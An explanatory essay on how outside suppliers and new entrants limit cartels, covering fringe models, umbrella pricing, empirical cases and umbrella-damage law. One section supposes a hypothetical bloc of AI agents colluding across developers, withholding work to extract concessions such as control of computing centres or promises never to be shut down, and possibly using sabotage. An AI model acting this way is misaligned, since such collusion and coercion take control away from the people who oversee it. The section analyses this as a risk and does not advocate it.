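# How outside entry limits cartels, and whether it would limit a bloc of AI agents

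## What are cartels, fringes and price umbrellas?

A cartel is a group of independent suppliers that jointly restricts output or raises prices. Its members may also divide up territory, assign each customer to one seller, or agree in advance who will win an auction. Most cartels are now illegal in most jurisdictions, though this was not so before the Second World War. States have often helped to set them up. *Cartels*, a dictionary entry by Levenstein and Suslow, cites a survey by Connor and Lande that puts the median overcharge, the amount by which a cartel raises its price, at about 25 per cent.

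Textbooks tend to use a stricter definition. OpenStax's *Principles of Economics 2e*, for example, defines a cartel as a group of firms that collude to produce the monopoly output and sell it at the monopoly price. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the empirical research and finds that most studies report some price increase, but very few report prices as high as a monopolist would set. The looser definition fits this evidence better. It also leaves room to ask what stops a cartel from charging more, and one answer is the suppliers who never joined.

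### A town with ten taxi firms

Suppose a town has ten taxi firms of equal size. Each extra ride in a day costs a firm more than the last, because drivers want more pay for late shifts and the firm has to use its older cars. The hundredth ride costs £10, the 120th £12, and so on in proportion. While the firms compete, the fare settles at £10. Each firm runs 100 rides a day, since another would cost it more than the fare, and residents take 1,000 rides in total.

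Eight of the firms now agree to charge £12. At that fare residents want only 880 rides a day, but each of the town's ten firms would gladly run 120, because even the 120th ride covers its cost. Together they would offer 1,200 rides, 320 more than residents want. Idle drivers would start to give discounts, and the fare would fall back. So a cartel that wants a higher price has to hold output below the competitive level, which means some firms must turn down profitable rides.

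The two firms outside the agreement have no reason to turn down rides, so they expand to 120 each. That leaves 640 rides for the eight members, or 80 each. Economists call this remainder the cartel's residual demand.

| | Competition at £10 | Eight firms agree on £12 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides in the town | 1,000 | 880 |
| Rides per cartel member | 100 | 80 |
| Rides per outside firm | 100 | 120 |
| Daily profit per cartel member | £500 | £640 |
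| Daily profit per outside firm | £500 | £720 |

Profit here means fares minus running costs. Rides in the town fall by 120, but the members have to cut 160 because the outsiders add 40. The outsiders also do better than the members, who raised the price.

The two outside firms are the competitive fringe, meaning suppliers outside the cartel that take its price as given and sell as much as is profitable at that price. The rise in their fares and profits is called the umbrella effect because the outsiders shelter under the cartel's high price. Even a resident who has only ever used an outside firm pays £12. The effect can also occur when outsiders are larger or less passive. Compass Lexecon (2025), an economics consultancy, gives the example of three firms, two of which collude. Some of the colluding firms' customers consider switching to the third, which may then find it profitable to raise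 its own price. Inderst, Maier-Rigaud and Schwalbe, in *Umbrella Effects*, show that the effect arises whether outsiders accept the market price or set their own prices with their rivals in mind.

The markup is the price minus the cost of one more unit. For a cartel member running 80 rides, the next ride costs about £8 and sells for £12, a markup of about £4. An outside firm stops at 120 rides because its markup there is zero.

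Entry means that a new supplier starts up. How readily that happens depends a good deal on sunk cost, the spending that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. A new taxi firm can resell its cars, but not the advertising that made its name known or a booking system that nobody else wants. The American merger guidelines of 1992 used sunk cost to distinguish two types of entrant, according to Business Law Today's *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines*. "Uncommitted entrants" were firms likely to start production within a year of a small but lasting price rise, while "committed entrants" had to take on significant sunk costs first. A minibus company in the next town that already has drivers and vehicles would be close to the first type. A start-up that has to build a fleet and a reputation belongs to the second, and must judge whether the £12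 fare will still hold once it has spent the money.

### Cheats and outsiders

The agreement can fail in two ways: a member may cheat by selling more than its share at a secret discount, or suppliers outside the agreement may take the business. The economist George Stigler named both in an influential paper, though he gave one much more space than the other.

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) is mostly about cheating. A cartel member whose next ride costs £8 can secretly sell it for £11 and make £3, so the agreement itself creates the temptation to break it. Whether the agreement holds then depends on whether the other members find out. If each secret discount has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered by a rival, a firm that gives discounts to n customers gets caught with probability 1 − (0.99)ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent for 100 customers and nearly 100 per cent for 1,000. Stigler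 concluded that collusion should hold up better with many small buyers than with a few large ones, and that a cartel with weak policing must keep its price close to the competitive level so that cheating earns little.

Later theorists were less pessimistic about cartels. They pointed out that members meet again and again, so a cheat puts future profits at risk. Levenstein and Suslow set out the standard test. Let Π be the cartel's total profit in one period, n the number of equal members, and δ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a member values a pound one period from now. A cheat with enough spare capacity can undercut slightly and take almost all of Π once, after which the cartel collapses. A loyal member collects Π/n in every period. Loyalty pays if

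Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … ≥ Π.

If the arrangement has no end date, this reduces to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten firms need at least 0.9. Patient firms in small groups can therefore sustain the arrangement without outside enforcement, at least when they can see what the others are doing.

None of this reasoning applies to an outsider, which has made no promise, has no quota for the cartel to cut, and can advertise its fares in the newspaper. In the taxi example, the two outside firms go from 20 per cent of the town's rides to 27 per cent even though every member keeps its word. Stigler gave entry one sentence, observing that the level of collusive prices depends on the conditions of entry as well as on how strongly buyers react to price. Levenstein and Suslow remark that most models ignore entry or assume it away.

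In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, cartels broke up most often because of entry or failed bargaining among their members, and only occasionally because of cheating. They lasted between about four and ten years on average, though many collapsed within one year and some survived for decades. Entry became more likely the longer a cartel lasted, since outsiders had more time to respond to its prices. These findings rest on cartels that prosecutors caught or whose papers survived, and nobody knows how the undetected ones differ. Stigler had already complained of a bias in the literature, because a conspiracy that avoids ruinous price-cutting is less likely to come to light. That bias would make cheating look more important than it is, so it does not explain why the studies found entry to be a more frequent cause.

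### The same question about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as writing software, trading or running a supply chain. An AI bloc, which is so far hypothetical, would be a group of agents that coordinate the terms on which they deal with humans and withhold their work, or threaten to, until people accept those terms. Their "price" could be money, a share of what the economy produces, control over computing centres or institutions, or some other concession, such as a promise never to shut certain systems down. The closest equivalent of a markup would be whatever humans concede beyond the cost of running the agents.

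The main reason to take this possibility seriously is the number of copies that could run at once. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it. If a model able to do the intellectual work of a person took 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run, the computation used to train it would be enough for 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or more than 300 million copies working for a year. If that many copies acted together, they would outmatch human institutions even without superhuman intelligence. Having many companies and governments each run their own AI systems would not help much if the systems sided with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that developers can duplicate software easily and so spread the cost of training over millions of instances.

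Whether agents from different developers would coordinate at all is disputed. A group that does coordinate faces the same problem as the taxi firms, because the more it demands, the more an outsider gains by offering the same work for less. The economics also applies only to a bloc that bargains, and it assumes that people remain free to take their business elsewhere. A bloc that could take what it wanted by force would not have to worry about its competitors' prices.

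A bloc of AI agents differs from a cartel of AI companies, in which managers at several firms agree on what to charge for access and the agents do as their operators tell them. In a bloc, the agents coordinate with each other, possibly across rival companies and against the wishes of all of them, so even fierce competition between the companies would not rule it out. Hammond and colleagues call cooperation between AI systems "collusion" when people want the systems to compete, and a bloc would be a large, deliberate case of it.

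Outside supply could come from three places. Developers keep training new models, and a new model does not yet belong to any bloc. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, could work as agents on hardware the bloc does not control. And people facing a bloc could commission a rival, as a town council might pay for its own taxis in response to £12 fares.

### What outsiders need in order to matter

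Outsiders can limit a cartel only if they exist, have enough capacity, survive the cartel's response, and prefer to stay outside. If any one of these four conditions fails, the cartel is free of that particular limit.

Outside competitors can be a fringe that is already trading or entrants that would appear if the price rose. Sunk costs matter most for entrants. Someone who commissions a new AI model pays for training before having any customers, and loses most of that money if the venture fails. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't pay for training.

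The outsiders' capacity determines how much they protect buyers. If the two independent taxi firms could supply any number of rides at £10 each, the agreement would fail immediately. Inderst and colleagues show more generally that a price-taking fringe with constant costs and unlimited capacity defeats any attempt by the cartel to raise the price. If instead the two firms owned three cars between them and could get no more, the members could almost ignore them. AI models fall between these cases, because copying one costs next to nothing but every copy needs chips and electricity to run.

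The most successful cartels also work actively to keep others out, according to *Cartels*. Some have fought joint price wars against financially weaker newcomers, as British shipping cartels did, or turned to governments for tariffs and regulations. Others have used joint sales agencies or patent pools to deny outsiders access to customers or technology. An AI bloc might try versions of all these, and it might also try sabotage, which the economic models don't account for.

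An outsider would seem to prefer staying out, since in the taxi example it makes £720 a day against a member's £640. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) proved that fringe firms earn more than members whenever all firms have the same rising costs and the fringe takes the cartel's price as given. They quote Stigler's earlier remark that other firms will cheer on the promoter of a merger, but each would earn more by not joining. A member that left, however, would make the cartel smaller and lower the price for everyone, so it might end up with less than it had inside. For this reason, d'Aspremont and colleagues found that some stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their firms care only about profit, whereas an AI agent might join a bloc whose aims it shared even if joining left it worse off, or turn down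 a profitable place in one because it shared the aims of the people it worked for.

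## How far do outside suppliers limit what a cartel can charge?

Most cartels are partial, meaning that they don't include every supplier in the market. According to *Umbrella Pricing and Cartel Size* (2021), about 60 per cent of the roughly 500 cartels with a known market share in one large data set were partial. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) cites an older study in which 53 of 54 well-known international cartels were partial. The citric acid cartel of the 1990s, for example, had about 60 per cent of world production when it formed, and no Chinese members.

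Economists have used much the same model of such markets for over a century. *Leader, Or Just Dominant?* (von der Fehr, 2010) traces it to Karl Forchheimer in 1908 and to Stigler, who gave it its modern form in 1940. Both modeled a single dominant firm, but the algebra is the same for a cartel whose members act as one.

### Subtracting the fringe from the market

Let D(P) be the quantity that buyers want at price P, and F(P) the quantity that the fringe offers. The cartel's residual demand is the difference:

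R(P) = D(P) − F(P).

The cartel now chooses its price as a monopolist would, with R in place of D. If each unit costs it c, its profit is (P − c) × R(P). A small price increase earns it more on each unit it still sells but loses it some sales, and its profit is highest when these two effects cancel out.

Suppose buyers want 200 − P units at price P, and the cartel can make any quantity at a cost of 40 a unit. The outside suppliers, or fringe, supply k(P − 40) units, which is nothing at a price of 40 and k more units for each increase of 1 in the price. So k measures how readily the fringe expands. Under competition the price would be 40, and buyers would take 160 units.

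Write m for the cartel's markup, P − 40. Residual demand is then 160 − (1 + k)m. Each time the cartel adds 1 to its price it loses 1 + k sales, one because buyers purchase less and k because outsiders sell more. Its profit, m × [160 − (1 + k)m], is zero when m is 0 and zero again when m is 160/(1 + k), and it peaks halfway between. The best price is therefore

P = 40 + 80/(1 + k).

| k | Price | Cartel's sales | Fringe's sales | Cartel's share | Cartel's profit |
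|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 100% | 6,400 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 67% | 3,200 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 57% | 1,600 |
| 9 | 48 | 80 | 72 | 53% | 640 |

The cartel sells 80 units in every row, and its profit is 6,400/(1 + k). Its sales stay constant because demand and fringe supply are straight lines and the outsiders' cheapest unit costs the same as the cartel's. With other curves, its sales would vary. Outsiders limit the cartel's price mostly through the sales they would make if the price rose. When k is 3, they sell 60 units at the cartel's price of 60, but at a price of 80 they would supply all 120 units that buyers want, and the cartel would sell nothing. On the standard diagram, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *The "Dominant Firm" and a Competitive Fringe* describes in words, the residual demand line meets the price axis at that price.

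### The markup formula

The same reasoning gives a formula for any smooth demand and supply curves. At the best price a small change in P leaves profit unchanged, so

R + (P − c)R′ = 0,

where R′ is the change in residual demand when the price rises by 1. Rearranging gives (P − c)/P = −R/(P × R′), so the markup as a fraction of the price is one divided by the elasticity of residual demand. An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when the price rises by 1 per cent. Because R is D minus F, its elasticity combines the responses of buyers and outsiders, and the result is

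(P − c)/P = s/(e + (1 − s)h).

Here s is the cartel's share of sales. When the price rises by 1 per cent, buyers cut their purchases by e per cent and outsiders raise their output by h per cent. The factor (1 − s) appears because a 3 per cent rise in output from outsiders with a small share of the market adds little to total supply. With no outsiders, s is 1 and the formula becomes 1/e, the ordinary result for a monopolist. The left-hand side is the Lerner index, a common measure of market power.

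In the example with k = 3, the price is 60 and s is 4/7. The value of e is only 3/7, because buyers facing a low price don't react much to a small increase. The fringe's elasticity h is 3. The denominator is therefore 3/7 + 9/7 = 12/7, which gives a markup of one third of the price, or 20 out of 60. The outsiders account for three quarters of that denominator. Without them, the cartel would charge these buyers 120, twice as much.

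All three quantities on the right of the formula depend on the price, and the formula holds only for their values at the cartel's own price. So nobody can calculate what a future cartel would charge from values measured in a competitive market.

### When outsiders cannot expand

Now give the fringe a fixed capacity of K units, which it sells in full as long as the price covers its costs. Residual demand is 200 − K − P, and the cartel's best price becomes

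P = 120 − K/2.

Each unit of outside capacity lowers the price by only half a unit, because the cartel responds by selling half a unit less. With K = 60, the price is 90. The outsiders sell 60 units, the same as in the row for k = 3, where the price was 60. The cartel can charge 30 more here because its rivals no longer produce more when the price rises, so h in the formula is zero.

It makes no difference whether those 60 units belong to one outsider or to sixty. The cartel is constrained by how much more outsiders would sell if it raised its price. Market share is a poor guide to this. The cartel charging 90 has 45 per cent of sales and the cartel charging 60 has 57 per cent, so ranking them by share would wrongly suggest that the second has more market power. EU competition law similarly uses share to judge single firms. Von der Fehr notes that a share of one half creates a presumption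 of dominance.

A cartel can also charge more when outsiders' costs are higher. White (2013), in *Monopoly and Dominant Firms*, describes a dominant firm whose better technology gives it lower costs than the fringe. If the outsiders' cheapest unit cost 60 in the example, so that they supplied 3(P − 60), the cartel's best price would rise from 60 to 67.50. It could shut them out by charging just under 60, but its profit would be about 2,800, compared with 3,025 at 67.50. White likewise concludes that a dominant firm generally does better to let the fringe keep selling.

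### Can the cartel stick to its price?

The price of 60 depends on an unstated assumption that the cartel moves first, the outsiders respond, and the cartel then sticks to its decision. Von der Fehr considers this often unreasonable, and the fixed-capacity case shows why. Suppose the cartel announces a price of 60 and the outsiders produce 60 units. Those units now exist whatever the cartel does next, and with outside output fixed at 60 units, the cartel's best price is 90. It would therefore like to go back on its announcement and cut its own output to raise the price.

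Outsiders who expect this will produce more than 60 units from the start. If neither side moves first, the market settles where the outsiders' output is the most profitable for them at the cartel's price, and that price is the most profitable for the cartel given their output. In the example, the price is then 72, and the outsiders sell 96 units while the cartel sells only 32. Buyers pay more than they would at the announced price, but the cartel's profit drops from 1,600 to 1,024, so it would gain from being able to bind itself to the announced price.

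The gap between the two prices is smaller, at most about 6.5 per cent, in von der Fehr's own example, where the dominant firm's costs also rise with output. Either way, the fringe keeps the price below the monopoly level. The first-mover version seems to fit decisions that are hard to undo, such as building some kinds of capacity. It is less convincing for prices, which a firm can usually change after seeing what its rivals do.

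### Why an outsider earns more than a member

So far we have assumed that the outsiders' costs rise with output while the cartel's do not, so we could learn little about how much a firm gains by staying out from comparing their profits. The comparison is fair in the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, where all firms have the same costs.

Outsiders earn more than members. An outsider could match a member's profit by making the same quantity and selling it at the same price. But members are holding back output, so at that quantity the next unit costs less to make than it sells for. The outsider can therefore increase its profit by making more, until the cost of one more unit rises to the price. In the town with ten taxi firms, an outside firm that ran 80 rides a day, as a member does, would make the same £640. It actually runs 40 more rides, which add £80.

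They also proved that each member earns more as the cartel grows. When an outsider joins, the enlarged cartel could leave the price and everyone's output as they were. Average profit per member would already be higher, because an outsider earns more than a member. The cartel can then raise profit further by dividing production evenly, which lowers total cost, and by choosing a new price. Existing members should therefore always welcome a recruit, though the recruit will have to give up some sales.

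Three colluding firms have hardly any power over the price when they face ten others that can all expand. Papahristodoulou (2018), in *Internal and External Cartel Stability*, calculates such a case, in which the price is about 34.4, compared with about 34.2 with no cartel. Because the cartel raises the price so little, an outsider has only a small advantage over a member. The outsider makes 24.4 units and earns 298.8, while the member makes 22.2 units and earns 296.3, a difference in earnings of less than 1 per cent.

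### Outsiders that watch the price themselves

A small farm naturally takes the market price as given. A firm with a tenth of the market is less likely to, because it knows that its extra output pushes the price down. Under Cournot behaviour, named after the nineteenth-century economist Augustin Cournot, each firm chooses its quantity with that effect in mind and treats its rivals' quantities as given. Shaffer's *Stable cartels with a Cournot fringe* analyses a cartel that moves before outsiders of this sort. It assumes that every firm, inside or outside the cartel, can make any quantity at the same constant unit cost.

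With demand of 200 − P and a unit cost of 40, an outsider that sells one more unit gains the markup on it, P − 40, but lowers the price by 1 on everything else it sells. It stops expanding when its output equals P − 40. N outsiders together therefore supply N(P − 40), which is the earlier fringe supply with N in place of k, and the price is

P = 40 + 80/(1 + N).

Three outsiders bring the price down to 60, and nine bring it down to 48, even though any one of them could serve the whole market at 40 a unit. Each outsider limits its sales to keep the price up, but when there are more outsiders, each sells less and so has less to gain from a high price.

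Staying outside is no longer always the better deal. The cartel as a whole sells 80 units however many outsiders there are, so a member does well when there are few others to share with. Take nine firms in all:

| | Three collude | Six collude |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 51.4 | 60 |
| Sales per member | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Sales per outsider | 11.4 | 20 |
| Profit per member | 305 | 267 |
| Profit per outsider | 131 | 400 |

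Shaffer finds that, in an industry of n firms, cartel members earn more than outsiders if the cartel has fewer than (n + 1)/2 members. Papahristodoulou finds a similar threshold when costs rise with output. In an industry of twelve firms, members of a three-firm cartel earn slightly more than outsiders, but members of a four-firm cartel earn slightly less. The size of a stable cartel also depends on how outsiders are assumed to behave. It can have only three members, however many firms there are, in an example by d'Aspremont and colleagues where outsiders take the price as given, but just over half the industry in Shaffer's model.

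### Cheating and retaliation

All these calculations assume that members keep to the agreed price. Bos and Harrington criticise the earlier models for this assumption. In their own model, firms with fixed capacities set prices in every period, and a single act of cheating ends the cartel permanently. Outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell all they can make, while members leave part of their capacity idle.

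Idle capacity tempts a member to cheat, because a slight price cut would put all of it to use. Bos and Harrington show that staying loyal is more profitable than cheating only if members sell at least a fraction 1 − δ of their capacity, where δ is again the weight a firm gives to a pound received one period from now.

If the cartel in the running example consists of five firms that can each make 40 units, its total capacity is 200. Without outsiders, it charges 120 and sells 80 units, or 40 per cent of its capacity, so a δ of 0.6 is enough to stop members from cheating. If outsiders supply a fixed 60 units, the cartel's best price falls to 90. At that price it sells only 50 units, a quarter of its capacity, and members need a δ of at least 0.75. If their δ is 0.7, they will cheat at 90, so the cartel has to lower its price to 80, where it sells 60 units and cheating is no longer worthwhile.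 The outsiders therefore lower the price by 30 by taking customers, and by another 10 by making members more tempted to cheat.

Levenstein and Suslow's survey of why cartels end counted entry and cheating as separate causes, but a member may start to cheat because outside suppliers have left it with a lot of idle capacity.

A cartel may also retaliate against the outsiders, which neither the one-period models nor Bos and Harrington's model allows for. An outsider that expects a price war if it grows may choose to sell less than F(P). Residual demand is then larger than the outsiders' costs alone would imply, so the cartel can charge more. An observer who saw only that the outsiders were not expanding could easily mistake their fear of a price war for a lack of capacity.

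### Time and product differences

Outsiders who can't expand this year may be able to within five years. In the example, the cartel can charge 90 while outsiders are limited to 60 units. If the high price lasts long enough for them to build more capacity and supply 3(P − 40), the cartel's best price drops to 60. A cartel that considers only this year's profit will overlook that later loss. Bos and Harrington report that the vitamin B1 cartel's share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 per cent in its first three years, as Chinese supply grew.

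A cartel's position can also improve over time when its product is a resource that runs out. D'Aspremont and colleagues point out in a note on this literature that if all firms start with equal reserves, the outsiders sell faster and run out first, leaving the cartel as the only seller. Economists still disagree about how to model such outsiders. *A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms* (2025) objects that the usual method, which treats all the outsiders as one representative firm, makes that firm somewhat irrational. In the paper's alternative model, many outsiders draw on a common deposit, and the cartel plans its whole path of extraction and prices knowing how they will jointly react.

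The models above also assume that buyers see no difference between the cartel's product and anyone else's. Where brands matter, some customers will accept a higher price before they switch, so a given amount of outside supply restrains the cartel less. As a rough illustration, if only a third of the outsiders' sales came at the cartel's expense, a fringe with k = 3 would restrain the cartel only as much as one with k = 1, and the price would be 80 instead of 60.

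American beer is a market of this kind. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) models a leading brewer that proposes an extra markup to a coalition of rivals, on top of the prices they would each have set independently. Brewers outside the coalition, the fringe, set their own prices at the same time as the members. Price leadership raised profits by an estimated 17 per cent in the fiscal years 2006 and 2007 and 22 per cent in 2010 and 2011, and mergers in the industry accounted for most of the estimated change. These figures come from fitting the model to prices and quantities, so they depend on how it assumes brewers would have competed without a leader.

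## Who outside the cartel gains from its high prices?

Customers who leave a cartel increase demand for other sellers, most of whom can then charge more without any agreement. Inderst and colleagues point out that these sellers don't need to know the cartel exists, because they only have to notice the change in their own sales.

The outside taxi firms took the cartel's fare as given. They offered the same product as the cartel, and when all sellers do that, buyers pay one price everywhere, so the umbrella effect is as large as the cartel's own price increase.

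A firm with its own brand chooses its price. Suppose such a firm can make each unit for 20 and sells 80 − 2p + P units, where p is its own price and P is its rivals' price. Its profit, (p − 20) × (80 − 2p + P), is highest at

p = 30 + P/4.

When the firm and its rivals all charge 40, the firm sells 40 units and makes a profit of 800. The rivals then form a cartel and raise their price to 60. If the firm stayed at 40, it would sell 60 units and make 1,200. It does slightly better by charging 45 and selling 50 units, for a profit of 1,250. Its customers therefore pay 5 more per unit, a quarter of the cartel's price increase, although the firm's costs have not changed.

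### What makes the effect large or small

Outsiders raise their prices more in response to a given increase in the cartel's price when their products are close substitutes for the cartel's. If the branded firm gained 1.5 sales instead of 1 each time the cartel added 1 to its price, it would raise its own price by 7.50 instead of 5. Outsiders also raise their prices more when they cannot easily expand, and the increase lasts longer when new firms find it hard to enter.

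The cartel's size also affects how much outsiders raise their prices. Inderst and colleagues calculate an example with ten identical firms, each selling its own version of a product. If two firms collude, they raise their prices by 2.7 per cent and the outsiders raise theirs by 0.2 per cent. If nine collude, they raise their prices by 34 per cent and the one remaining outsider raises its price by 7.6 per cent.

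The effect can reach products not normally considered part of the same market. Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a single owner of all the products in it could profitably raise their price by 5 to 10 per cent for about a year. A ferry cartel that raised its fares by 10 per cent might lose few passengers to airlines. If it raised them by 50 per cent, many more would consider flying, and air fares could rise too.

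Some of the outsiders' customers may gain. Suppose flour is too heavy to transport far, but bakers sell bread across the whole country. If millers in the north form a cartel, northern bread becomes more expensive and southern bakers sell more. They need more flour, so southern millers can raise their prices. The southern bakers pay more for flour, but they may still gain because their northern rivals' costs have risen further. An investigator who looked only at the price of southern flour would conclude that the cartel had hurt southern bakers, even if they had gained. People who buy bread pay more in both regions.

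### Store-brand coffee

A retailer that sells its own brand alongside a cartel's brands may raise or lower the price of its own brand. *Cartel Damage Mitigation from Retailers' Store Brands* (Inderst, Kotschedoff and Kuhlmann, 2022) examined ground coffee in Germany, where the main brand manufacturers fixed prices from at least 2000 until 2008. Retailers' own brands had about a quarter of the market. Specialised roasters or the retailers themselves made almost all of the store-brand coffee, so the cartel should not have raised its cost.

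Let S and B be the retailer's sales of store-brand and branded coffee, and s and b their retail prices. Each packet costs the retailer c for the store brand and w for the cartel's brand. The retailer has set s correctly when a small change in it leaves profit the same:

S + (s − c)S′ + (b − w)B′ = 0.

S′ and B′ are the changes in the two quantities when s rises by 1. S′ is negative because shoppers buy less store-brand coffee, and B′ is positive because some of them switch to the cartel's brand.

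When the cartel raises w, the retailer passes on part of the increase by raising b. Shoppers move to the store brand, so S grows and a higher s becomes more attractive to the retailer. But the retailer absorbs the rest of the increase, so its margin on each branded packet, b − w, shrinks. That gives it a reason to cut s and steer shoppers towards its own coffee. Theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger, except for a discounter that sells only its own brand and so has no branded margin to lose.

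The researchers used household purchase records from five retail groups to estimate how retail coffee prices followed the price of raw beans in 2009–2012, after the cartel had ended. From that relationship, they calculated what coffee would have cost in 2002–2008 without the cartel. Store-brand prices were 20.3 per cent above this estimate, compared with 15 to 33 per cent for the cartel's brands. Shoppers overpaid by about €1,093 million in total, including €365 million on store brands. Hard discounters collected roughly €249 million of the overpayment on store brands.

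The researchers call these figures illustrative because they had no data on the wholesale prices the cartel fixed. The figures also include the effects of any other change in German coffee retailing around 2008 that bean prices don't capture.

### Evidence from cement, detergents and milk

Cement is closer to the textbook case of an identical product. Hüschelrath and Veith (2011), in *The Impact of Cartelization on Pricing Dynamics*, used about 340,000 transactions from 36 customers of German cement producers, including both cartel members and outsiders. They compared prices before and after the cartel broke down in early 2002, controlling for region, cement strength, the customer's yearly purchases and construction activity.

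Net of rebates, cement cost about €16 a tonne more during the cartel than afterwards, when it averaged about €59. Members' and outsiders' net prices did not differ significantly. Outsiders had lower list prices, averaging €90 over the whole period against members' €103, but members gave larger rebates, 24 per cent against 17 per cent.

The €16 may overstate the effect. The cartel's members argued in court that a price war had pushed prices below the competitive level after the breakdown, and Hüschelrath and Veith did not estimate that level. Their data came from Cartel Damage Claims, a company that buys customers' claims and sues cartels, and which therefore had an interest in a large figure. The finding that outsiders charged about as much as members does not depend on the size of the overcharge.

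Evidence from other industries is more mixed. According to *Umbrella Pricing and Cartel Size*, Laitenberger and Smuda (2015) found that umbrella losses made up a large part of German customers' losses from the European detergent cartel. Bos and colleagues (2019) found suggestive evidence of umbrella effects in some, but not all, of the industries they examined.

Where suppliers bid for contracts, the auction rules can decide whether there is any umbrella effect. Suppose supplying a school with milk would cost an outsider 5 and two cartel members 6 and 8. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Bidders then do best to bid their costs, so the cartel's lowest-cost member still bids 6. The outsider wins and receives 6, as it would have without the cartel. In a first-price auction, the winner receives its own bid, so every bidder adds a markup to its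 cost. The cartel's bidder faces fewer rivals and adds a larger markup, and an outsider that expects this can add more too.

School districts in Texas bought milk through first-price auctions and announced every bid publicly. *Bid Rigging and Umbrella Damages* (Asker, Caoui and colleagues, 2023) summarises Caoui's study of 1,034 of these auctions between 1980 and 1992. Pure Milk, the largest supplier outside the cartel, bid 6.2 per cent higher on average when it faced the cartel, after adjustment for factors such as raw milk prices and the distance to the school. Only about a tenth of its bids were in cartel territory, and districts there may have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

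Caoui also estimated the dairies' costs and simulated the same auctions without collusion. Pure Milk's winning bids against the cartel were 1.6 to 6.4 per cent above the simulated ones, and the cartel's own were 4.9 to 6.4 per cent above. The overcharge on a contract Pure Milk won was at least 35 per cent of that on a contract the cartel won.

### Who can claim the money back?

An outsider's customers have overpaid, but the outsider has broken no law. In Europe, they may be able to claim damages from the cartel's members instead, following the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Kone AG and Others v ÖBB-Infrastruktur AG* (2014). Kone, Otis, Schindler and ThyssenKrupp had taken part in a lift and escalator cartel. A subsidiary of the Austrian railways had bought from firms outside the cartel. It claimed about €1.8 million from the cartel's members, arguing that the outside firms had adapted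 their prices to the cartel's.

Austrian law ruled out such claims because the outsider's own decision about what to charge broke the chain of causation. The Court replied that the outsider had made that decision by looking at a market price the cartel had distorted, so national law could not exclude these claims altogether. A claimant still has to show that the cartel was liable to have an umbrella effect in that market, and that its members could not have ignored this. The Court left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether the railway subsidiary could show this.

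American law lets anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation sue for three times the loss, but judges have limited who can sue. Hausfeld and Scher, whose law firm represents claimants, review the decisions in *Umbrella Liability* (2020) and favour allowing umbrella claims.

| Appeals court | Case | Umbrella claims |
|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, 1979 | *Mid-West Paper* | Refused, though later rulings narrowed the decision |
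| Fifth Circuit, 1979 | *Beef Industry* | Allowed |
| Ninth Circuit, 1982 | *Petroleum Products* | Refused where goods passed through several sellers; left open for direct sales |
| Seventh Circuit, 2003 | *U.S. Gypsum* | Allowed |
| Second Circuit, 2016 | *Gelboim* | No ruling, but the judges had doubts |

The beef case was a mirror image of the usual one, since retailers had allegedly conspired to pay less and the claimants had sold to other retailers. (*Umbrella Pricing and Cartel Size* lists it among the refusals, which appears to be a mistake.)

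In *Mid-West Paper*, a grocer had bought bags from competitors of the alleged conspirators. The judges thought it too hard to work out what those competitors would otherwise have charged. They also objected that the conspirators had gained nothing from the grocer's loss. The European Court of Justice rejected a similar objection in *Kone*, holding that compensation need not depend on the wrongdoer's profit.

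The Third Circuit has since limited its refusal, as *In Re Processed Egg Products Antitrust Litigation* (2018) shows. Food manufacturers had bought egg products from alleged conspirators, but many of the eggs came from farms outside the alleged conspiracy. The court let the claims go ahead because the manufacturers had bought directly from the accused firms.

In *Gelboim*, investors accused 16 banks of manipulating an interest rate that affected trillions of dollars of transactions. Only a small percentage of those transactions involved the banks, and the Second Circuit feared that liability for the rest could bankrupt all 16.

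The US Supreme Court had not ruled on umbrella claims when Hausfeld and Scher wrote. A dispute that reached it in 2026 concerns the related question of whether a company can sue over an allegedly fixed price that it refused to pay. A trial court dismissed a claim by the television company DIRECTV because it had never paid the alleged overcharge, according to the legal database Casemine, but the Second Circuit ruled in DIRECTV's favour. The defendants' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to overturn that decision and describes the appeals courts as split. DIRECTV (2026) denies this and replies that no appeals court has adopted the defendants' proposed rule, under which only those who bought from the conspirators could sue over price-fixing. DIRECTV is not an outsider's customer, but that rule would also prevent outsiders' customers from suing.

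### Could compensation make cartels larger?

One argument for umbrella claims is that they deter collusion. If a cartel must pay for outsiders' overcharges as well as its own, collusion is less profitable and fewer firms should attempt it. The European Court of Justice relied on this argument in *Kone*, and the economists Blair and Maurer had called it obvious in 1982.

In *Umbrella Pricing and Cartel Size*, Napel and Welter accept the argument for a cartel of fixed size, proving that liability lowers its price and makes the agreement harder to sustain. They object that the size may change. A cartel that includes the whole industry has no outsiders, so umbrella claims cost it nothing, whereas a small cartel may owe compensation on far more sales than it makes. Liability therefore makes large cartels relatively more attractive.

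In their numerical example, five firms can each make 3 units at no cost, and buyers want 10 − p units at price p. The authorities have a one-in-five chance of catching a cartel in each period. If caught, its members pay a fine of half their profit and refund the overcharge to their own customers. The firms care almost as much about future profits as present ones.

Without umbrella claims, two firms collude and charge 0.50. Each of the other three sells 3 units at just under that price and earns about 1.50. None of them joins the cartel, because if one did, the larger cartel would charge 2 but each member would expect to earn only about 0.93 after fines and refunds.

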